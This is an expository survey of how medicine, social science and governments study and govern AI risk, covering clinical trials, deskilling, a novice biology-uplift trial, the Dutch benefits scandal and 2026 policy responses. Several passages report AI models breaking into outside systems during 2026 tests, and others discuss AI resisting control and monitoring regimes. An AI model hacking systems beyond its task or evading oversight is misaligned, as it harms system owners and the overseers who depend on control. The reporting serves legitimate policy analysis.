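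For ethical reasons, the researchers did not let the model's advice affect patients' treatment, so they could not measure whether anyone recovered faster. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. This conclusion is a judgement about where to spend money, and a cheaper or better model could change it.

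### Losing skills

Clinicians who get used to AI may do worse when it is wrong or unavailable. In an experiment that Sánchez reports, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system gave them the right answer, but 46% when it gave them a wrong one. Wrong answers were far more common than they would be in a real hospital, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

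The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors had started using AI to find growths during some colonoscopies. Researchers compared the colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

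If AI caused that drop, patients who had colonoscopies without AI were worse off because their doctors had used it with other patients. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as which patients were examined without AI. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial offers some reassurance about whether doctors lose skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences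 between patients, the final share was no better than the share before AI. Among experienced doctors, the share stayed at around 27% throughout.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect a green box to appear around every growth may look less carefully on days when they work without AI, then become careful again after a few weeks without it. If so, the danger is greatest in hospitals where AI is available only some of the time. The Norwegian results suggest that a lasting loss of skill as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but six or seven doctors in each group are too few to rule out a smaller loss.

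### Can a chatbot help a beginner make a virus?

One of AI safety researchers' greatest worries is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models already beat experts on some written tests of virology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) also used a randomized trial, to test whether the models' knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory.

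Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

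Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The chatbots may still have made a difference. The trial had only nine successes in total, so its result is compatible with chatbots cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The chatbot group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although it could not rule out no effect.

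Participants in both groups named YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any chatbot. Much laboratory work depends on knowing what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, and a video may teach that better than text.

The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on virology tests did not give ordinary beginners a large advantage in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the danger of an attack. A terrorist group might have more time, money or talent than the average student, and might need to succeed only once. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the successful participants did not show that they could do the whole job alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them have since improved.

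### The objection that trials come too late

Computer scientists who build or test frontier models can fairly object that medicine's method is too slow for AI. A drug is the same molecule after its trial as before, but newer AI models can replace the tested ones before the results are out. Bean and colleagues published their results almost 16 months after they finished collecting data, and two new models came out during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran from 2021 to 2025. A regulator who waited for such evidence on every model would always be assessing one that had already been replaced.

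*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) argues that expert review of individual answers can't keep up with new models, and presents a benchmark designed to measure harm more quickly. The benchmark uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Researchers can score a new model against these ratings without convening the panel again.

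The worst of 31 models made at least one potentially severe error in about 22% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Around three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test. Always recommending no action would have led to a severe error in about 29% of cases. The best models were safer than ten general physicians who worked on a subset of the cases without AI, so refusing to use a model can harm patients too.

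But this benchmark measures the harm that would follow if people carried out the advice exactly, which they often don't. Developers would like to replace human participants with simulated ones, and Bean and colleagues tested this by having a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Until simulations improve, researchers need some trials with real people to find out which faster tests they can trust.

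Raman and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the phases of drug trials. Developers would start with benchmarks, then check a small sample of real conversations, and run large trials only for questions that can't be answered without observing how people behave. This would probably work for a health chatbot, where the same weaknesses in communication may persist from one model to the next. Someone would need the authority to delay a release if a stage goes badly, which is partly a matter for medical device law.

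The objection is stronger for catastrophes. No ethics committee would approve a trial that exposed people to an engineered epidemic, and a trial of superintelligent AI would have no control group if the AI affected the whole world. Researchers can test only substitutes, such as a harmless virus or a simulated break-in, and these may not measure the real danger, which is the same problem of construct validity that tests of models have. If researchers accepted only evidence from randomized trials, they would therefore have to dismiss every warning of an unprecedented disaster, including correct ones.

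### Doctors and the end of the world

Doctors have never followed such a rule consistently. During the Cold War, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War campaigned for disarmament by explaining how a nuclear war would affect people's health, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In 2023 the editors of *The Lancet* and other journals asked health professionals to warn the public and political leaders about the danger in *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023).

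Richard Armitage of the University of Nottingham's medical school wants doctors to do the same for AI. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, argues that systems at or above human level could threaten humanity's survival, either because people use them to make weapons or because the systems pursue harmful goals and resist control. One of his examples is an AI that is told to control infectious disease and puts everyone in quarantine. He wants a coalition of health professionals to study such dangers and explain them to politicians and the public, who tend to trust doctors.

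The nuclear comparison shows that doctors can reasonably speak about a disaster before it happens, but it supports only part of this argument. When doctors campaigned against nuclear war, two cities had already been bombed, and physicians knew about burns and radiation sickness from treating the survivors. But medical training gives no special insight into whether an AI system would resist being switched off. On that question, Armitage relies on AI researchers' forecasts and technology leaders' warnings, so this part of his case is no stronger than theirs. Doctors have more to add on engineered diseases, because they know how infections spread and how quickly hospitals fill up.

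Most of the medical research described here is about more immediate dangers, as are the worries about privacy and liability that physicians report in surveys. Bielick and colleagues want hospitals to test each model on their own patients and for its intended task, and to keep testing it. They also want the people most at risk from biased models to share in decisions about how to judge and use them. A review they cite found that only 21 of 10,880 publications on healthcare AI reported any community involvement. They think a hospital that can't afford to check a model perhaps shouldn't use it. That standard is demanding for the poorest hospitals and could deny their patients a useful tool.

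Armitage notes that the medical literature contains very little on the threat from artificial general intelligence. Doctors can take that threat seriously and still focus on patient safety, because they can count missed cancers and wrongly refused treatments and change a hospital's practice when they find too many. They have no comparable way to measure or reduce the risk of extinction.

Other public health writers want to address both current harms and catastrophic risks. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) proposes a global treaty to cover risks including insurance algorithms that discriminate against minorities and AI that escapes human control. The treaty would resemble the pandemic accord that governments were negotiating at the time. Faerron Guzmán adds that health professionals have experience of successful treaties, such as the World Health Organization's tobacco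 convention. However, researchers had decades of data on smokers' deaths by the time governments negotiated that convention, while a treaty on the gravest AI risks would have to come before the deaths it was meant to prevent.

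## How social scientists study AI risk

Social scientists study how AI harms people, and they also study the people who decide which harms count as risks. For example, outside researchers could show how often the Epic Sepsis Model failed, but not why so many hospitals had trusted it. Social scientists can investigate that by talking to the people who bought it and reading their contracts.

### Four ways to study a chatbot in a clinic

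Suppose a clinic lets a chatbot answer patients' first questions. Social scientists could study it in several ways. The findings in this table are invented.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Asks people about their experiences and reasons | Patients hide symptoms because they think their insurer can read the chat | People forget, or give a flattering account |
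| Observation | Watches people work for weeks or months | Receptionists send everyone to the chatbot when the queue gets long | It is slow, and people may behave differently when watched |
| Document analysis | Reads contracts, emails, laws and minutes | The clinic cut nurses' hours before it had finished testing the chatbot | Organisations choose what to write down and release |
| Case study | Combines methods to reconstruct one event | A nurse warned about the chatbot, but her manager had no duty to act | The case may be unusual |

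An interviewer can ask open questions and hear about problems that nobody had thought to test, whereas benchmark designers have to decide in advance what to measure.

The interest in who defines risks comes largely from science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make, trust and use scientific knowledge and technologies. STS scholars argue that the way a problem is defined favours certain solutions and experts. *Making problems* (Moats, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the European Commission's climate policy, which framed climate change as a matter for technical solutions and industrial partners. That left less room for changing people's behaviour, or for social scientists. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly argues that computer scientists and software engineers dominate AI safety, so they naturally use the technical tools they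 know.

According to TIME, Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, investigates the AI industry's reliance on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. It also investigates the beliefs of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted an algorithm, the "risk classification model", that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the model's role from government papers, records of parliamentary debates and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

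The model gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The tax authorities had also kept secret blacklists for two decades, which mixed credible signs of fraud with unsubstantiated ones. According to a news article preserved in the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist also raised a parent's score, and an audit found a focus on people with "a non-Western appearance". The model was also self-learning, so it could change how it worked without a programmer specifying the change.

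When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The official handling a case could not see what information the score was based on.

The institution caused the rest of the damage. Officials treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, as fraud and demanded large repayments immediately, in one lump sum. The tax authorities had to seize enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue families whether or not the accusations were correct. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer.

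The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and some couples divorced. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay the childcare allowance she had received since 2008. It is unclear why the authorities picked her, but if Amnesty International's date for the model is right, the model cannot have been the reason, because it came into use a year after her letter arrived.

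The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021. That January the cabinet announced a fixed sum in compensation for victims. Amnesty International objected that the payment did not reflect each family's losses or redress the discrimination. It called for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in such scores, a public register of government algorithms, and independent oversight.

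Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority believes "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026). The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* describes how benefit agencies in Denmark and France have also used algorithms that assign people a higher risk because of their nationality or low income.

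### What a test of the model would have missed

A computer scientist with access to the model could have submitted pairs of applications that were identical except for citizenship, and compared the scores. This would have exposed the discrimination, which parents had no way of proving from their own letters. But whether a family was ruined also depended on what officials did next:

chance of ruin = chance of selection × chance that officials find a mistake × chance that a mistake leads to a ruinous demand

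In a hypothetical example, the model selects 10% of non-Dutch families and 5% of Dutch families for investigation. Officials find a small mistake in 40% of the selected files, and every mistake leads to a ruinous demand, so 4% of non-Dutch families and 2% of Dutch families are ruined. If programmers change the model to select 5% of each group, it passes the test for discrimination, but the authorities still ruin 2% of families over small mistakes. If officials leave the model unchanged but let families correct their mistakes, hardly anyone is ruined, although non-Dutch families are still investigated at twice the rate.

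A test of accuracy might even have made the model look good. The model was supposed to find inaccurate applications, and a missing signature makes an application inaccurate, so selecting an honest family that had forgotten to sign a form would have counted as a success.

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. Its evidence shows how the model could contribute to the harm, but not how many of the victims the model selected or how many the authorities would have accused without it. Estimating those numbers would require the scores and case files of a large sample of families. Amnesty International campaigns on human rights and was looking for violations, but it sent its findings to the government and included the replies, and the data protection authority had separately investigated the use of nationality.

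### Three jobs and three ideas of risk management

Most rules for managing AI risk assume that developers, testers and regulators can follow the same general procedure. A group of ethnomethodologists (sociologists who study how people get their everyday work done) asked what managing risk involves in practice. They spoke to three employees of a medical device company, a security specialist who works on machine learning in vehicles, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The conversations had no set questions and lasted about five hours in total.

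For the device makers, much of the risk came from how customers used their product. One team had built a model that could output "I don't know" and pass about 10% of medical images to a person. Some customers disliked the extra work and wanted more automation, even if that meant more errors. In England, the same kind of automation produced different error rates when customers used it at two points in their screening process. The device makers also saw the regulator as a business risk, since changing a device's intended use could require a new clinical trial and cause a delay of up to 18 months.

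The security specialist managed risk by attacking systems. For example, shining bright lights at a car's sensors could make it brake. It would be a disaster if 40 million vehicles did this within an hour, even though stopping one car when its sensors are unreliable seems sensible. When asked how an engineer could confidently approve such a system, the specialist said, "I honestly don't know how to do that." Some safety engineers who had to approve a braking system did not know that it contained machine learning.

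The regulator worried about device classification and the pace of software updates. The classification rules said little about automation, so they did not clearly distinguish software that advises a doctor to act from software that acts unless the doctor objects. Developers also update software much faster than regulators can approve it, and many small updates could add up to a device that nobody has assessed.

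Each of these people could do their own job well and leave the others' problems unsolved. But the study included only one security specialist and one regulator, so the differences may have come from the industries or the individuals. The researchers reply that a qualitative study needs new insight more than a large sample, and that other people in these jobs must face similar problems. That is a fair argument that the problems exist, but it does not show how common or serious they are. The researchers' claim that general rules cover none of these risks also seems too strong, since they themselves cite official guidance on models that keep learning after sale.

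Confidentiality limited what the researchers could learn. The device company required a non-disclosure agreement and approved what they published, and many other potential participants refused to speak on the record. The findings therefore probably leave out the risks that most embarrass companies.

### AI safety as a community

Social scientists have studied how AI safety researchers produce knowledge and why they trust it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines this in online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imagined computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI safety and goes to work for a company that builds language models. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped her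 choices are also shaping what journalists and governments think about AI.

Money helped this community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to people and organisations concerned with the long-term future. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors used the money to take time off teaching without asking about the ideas behind it. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing. Ahmed also said that forum members had advised one another to play down links to effective altruism, and contrasted this with the disclosures expected when the tobacco industry pays for research.

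One fear is that people who share friends, funders and jargon will stop noticing their own mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code requiring researchers to document their work and share it publicly, so that outsiders could check claims without trusting the people who made them. This would make bad experiments easier to catch, but it would do less to address a shared assumption that leads everyone to run the same kind of experiment.

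Other evidence suggests that the AI safety community is less uniform. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by AI with harmful goals. *What holds AI safety together* describes the field, on the basis of its co-authorship network, as a "trading zone" where institutions exchange money, computing power and ideas but remain independent.

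These findings may be compatible. Newcomers pick up a common outlook from forums and careers advice, so a study of those sources is likely to find unity. Co-authorship records show where people work later, and a study of them may find division because companies and universities have different rules and secrets.

Both sides have contributed to the community's separateness. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that people in AI safety are probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own system, these researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Critics can be insular too. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work. They did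 so partly because earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative or told their authors not to "name power".

The AI safety community's influence is also hard to measure. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the 2023 extinction statement. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to an AI policy plan from a group of US senators that included a section on risks but made headlines for its focus on innovation. A speech that echoes an idea shows that the idea reached a politician, but to measure its influence, researchers would need to know what the politician would have done without it.

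### Does it matter where an idea came from?

In 2024 Gebru and Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They argue that racist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for the harm they do.

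In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said that profit explains why large companies invested in AI laboratories but not why people founded them. According to Torres, DeepMind's founders were inspired by the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, acknowledged that many employees of these companies reject its ideas or have never heard of them.

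Critics say this guilt by association is too broad. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* argues that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments and which many people outside these movements practice.

A more basic reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, who established the case for randomized experiments, was a eugenicist, and doctors still rightly use randomized trials. Similarly, the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 are evidence about the claim that an AI system might escape human control, whatever its first proponents believed about eugenics.

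A claim's origins matter more when people are asked to take it on trust, because a shared ideology can make several experts' warnings less independent than they look. The history of a term can also clarify its meaning. Torres points out that some longtermists count our technologically altered descendants as "humanity", so they could say that humanity had survived even if our species had disappeared. People who join a campaign against "human extinction" might want to know about this usage, but many who fear extinction from AI mean that everyone could die.

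Gebru and Torres propose that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can work out what it means for such a system to be safe. A system meant to do everything is much harder to test. Someone who thinks the link to eugenics is far-fetched could still accept this argument, and so could someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI.

### One word, several meanings

In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer explained how groups can work together without agreeing. The groups share a "boundary object", a thing or idea that each can interpret in its own way but all still recognise as the same thing. Star later warned against applying the term to everything that is open to interpretation, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026).

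Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that "AI safety" is a boundary object, a term that different groups share but interpret differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as including protection from discrimination by systems in normal use. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, was mainly about preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe by one standard and dangerous by the other. The term's breadth is politically useful because a single presidential order on AI safety could cover both civil rights and biological weapons.

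Challenging a definition works best when people know that they disagree about it. During the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Her audience almost certainly understood that she was challenging the summit's definition of safety.

People often don't notice the difference. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which is about psychological vocabulary, calls a term a "counterfeit boundary object" when each group wrongly believes that the other uses it in the same way. For instance, an engineer might say that a model "deceives" whenever its output misleads a tester, while a minister takes the word to mean that the model intends to lie. "Safety" can mislead people in the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that many researchers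 use the term "AI safety research" more narrowly than they would define it, so a government that pays for such research in the hope of preventing another benefits scandal could receive a study of how to control superintelligence.

"Fair" is just as hard to define. A computer scientist might call the Dutch model fair if it selected equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch families who had made no mistakes. A lawyer might object to any use of nationality, and a parent might object to losing years of benefits over a signature. Moats and colleagues disagree with the many AI policy reports that recommend agreeing on definitions first. Their own project brought together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to map the field of AI ethics, and they say friction within the team led them to rethink the problem. They want funders to provoke such differences, though with care, because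 arguments are harder on some team members than others. This is good advice for a research team that has a few years to work, but a legislator eventually has to put one definition in the law.

### What ten interviews can show

Technical researchers often distrust small studies. In 2026, one told Bo and colleagues that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another interviewee complained of an "obsession with scaling" and said "you can still learn a lot from 10 people".

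Both have a point. If a problem affects 20% of a chatbot's users, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen users has experienced it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Ten careful interviews will probably uncover a common problem and may explain how it arises, but they give only a very rough estimate of how many users it affects. If three of the ten people report the problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If a problem affects one user in a thousand, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the ten has had it.

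Bo and colleagues' study shows that interviews can reveal obstacles that decide what particular people study, even when a survey finds those obstacles minor on average. On a scale from 0 to 4, survey respondents gave damage to their careers an average rating of 0.93, the lowest of 12 obstacles to doing research with people. In the interviews, however, one doctoral student described hiding an interest in AI's social effects from a supervisor who wanted better benchmark scores. Another researcher avoided studies with people for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

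Money was a more common obstacle. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI. It would have cost about $300,000, whereas another interviewee said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The interviewees volunteered, so they probably value research with people more than the field as a whole does. Bo and colleagues also warn against adding a few participants to a weak study to make it look credible, which they call "human-washing".

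The survey respondents thought research with people was less useful for studying future harms. Researchers cannot interview survivors of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, or estimate its probability through fieldwork. But social scientists can still study how organisations respond to early warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined NASA's records and interviewed people involved in the *Challenger* disaster. She found that over several years engineers as well as managers had come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals as normal. Researchers could look for the same process in an AI company, for example by studying how Anthropic decided to drop the training exercises that might have made Mythos 5 safer. They would need access to the company's staff and internal records, and the freedom to publish what they found.

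## How national governments decide which AI risks matter

A country's AI priorities depend partly on which government agency takes charge of the subject. Agencies can sometimes force a company to hand over internal records that a sociologist would have to ask for. Which records they demand depends on the job legislators gave them, often long before large language models existed. A consumer agency looks for customers who were misled, while an intelligence service looks for foreign threats.

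After AI models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, officials in every country could read the companies' accounts, but they had very different legal powers to respond.

| Office | Main concern with AI | Evidence it can get | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Hacking, weapons and American leadership in AI | What companies agree to share, plus notice of incidents | Unclear |
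| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Customers who were misled or harmed | Documents and testimony, by legal demand | Changes in business practices |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control | Access that companies agree to give | Nothing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Forbidden content and threats to social order | Safety assessments before launch, details of training data and algorithms | Corrections, or suspension of a service |

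### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models. They will monitor the models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to check it again. An independent board committee will then make sure the problems get fixed.

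The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Companies are also supposed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, a provision that follows directly from the incidents. Mascellino's account of the risks does not include discrimination or job losses.

The accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also prefers working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A practical argument for this approach is speed, since the companies signed within weeks of the latest incidents, whereas a law could have taken years. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a voluntary commitment between the White House and AI companies as a path to self-regulation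 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left important questions open.

The people involved in the accord disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Both could sign it because its text mentions that laws might follow.

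*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. The companies must form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set the standards themselves, so a company could pass its audit by setting a low standard and meeting it.

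Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors, and calls this a giant loophole in the deal (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but her question is a good one after Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that even a fully independent auditor would struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

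The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, negotiated the deadlines. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Within days, the task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents, after what officials called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. It is unclear what the task force could do on its own authority if a company refused.

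"Super intelligence" here just means AI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an order Trump signed on the same day as the accord tells federal agencies to use the new term but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. Safety researchers use almost the same word for systems far beyond human ability, whereas a federal memo on the risks of super intelligence could now be about a chatbot that books appointments.

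### What a consumer agency can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has clearer powers than the task force. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their consumer protection purpose to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

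American law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The law is hard to apply to the break-ins, since the victims were mostly other organisations rather than chatbot subscribers. This may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials. If a company advertised its models as safe while its staff were warning that they weren't, the FTC could bring a case about the advertising without having to decide how dangerous the models are.

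The same law could give the accord some force, because a company that publicly promises an outside audit and doesn't get one may have deceived its customers. But the FTC would have to prove that the promise mattered to those customers, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. It can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company disobeys.

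FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The companies therefore discuss voluntary promises with an official whose agency is investigating them. That may make them more cooperative, but it also gives the White House a way to pressure companies it dislikes, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening.

Earlier, in 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they limited harm to children and what they did with personal information from conversations. It can issue such orders without suspecting a particular company of breaking the law. So the agency has pursued both harm to teenagers and models that hack, and it would not have needed to decide which matters more.

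### American states and the definition of a catastrophe

State officials can also investigate and sue AI companies themselves. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of its users. In October, a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

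California has gone further on catastrophic risks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025 after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, or face fines. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons, certain serious crimes by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or AI that escapes its developer's control.

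Anthropic's four break-ins probably would not have qualified as critical incidents under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's incidents caused no known injuries, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. A legislator who wanted early warnings might prefer a lower threshold, but a very low one would give officials too many reports about trivial errors.

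*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect policy well beyond the state. However, the federal government may prevent other states from copying them. A White House proposal would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Supporters want companies to face one set of rules instead of fifty. Critics can fairly ask what those rules would contain, since the accord is voluntary.

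### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Britain founded the world's first government AI safety institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding policy paper, gave it the job of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, loss of control and harm to society, including bias. The paper stated that the institute would not be a regulator. Existing regulators kept responsibility for AI in their own fields. The data protection authority, for example, can demand information from a company and fine it.

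In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and closer ties to defence scientists. It stopped focusing on bias, and the announcement said it would not focus on freedom of speech either.

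Kyle argued that a government's main job is to protect its citizens, and that the institute's work would not really change. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that security had been the focus from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to dropping bias from the institute's remit. Both sides had a point. The institute had always spent much of its effort on weapons and hacking, and Britain's equality law still applies to biased algorithms. But the equality regulator has nothing like the institute's technical staff or access to unreleased models, so biases that only an expert could detect are now less likely to be found.

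"Security" also suggests an enemy, but an AI system can go wrong without anyone intending it to. The institute still worked on loss of control after the name change. Its research agenda of May 2025 covered autonomous systems, and that summer it launched an international fund for alignment research, initially worth £15 million. The new name therefore reflects how ministers wanted to present the institute more than the full range of its work.

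The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI for hidden dangers, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American products. Biased software has already harmed identifiable people, while nobody is known to have killed anyone with an AI-designed pathogen, so "demonstrable" must refer to risks that testers can show in a laboratory rather than harms that have already happened.

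Companies give both institutes early access to models by agreement. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the American center assess models before release. This lets government scientists see a model while there is still time to fix it, but because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can withdraw access. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out what officials have failed to test for. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI policy asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models.

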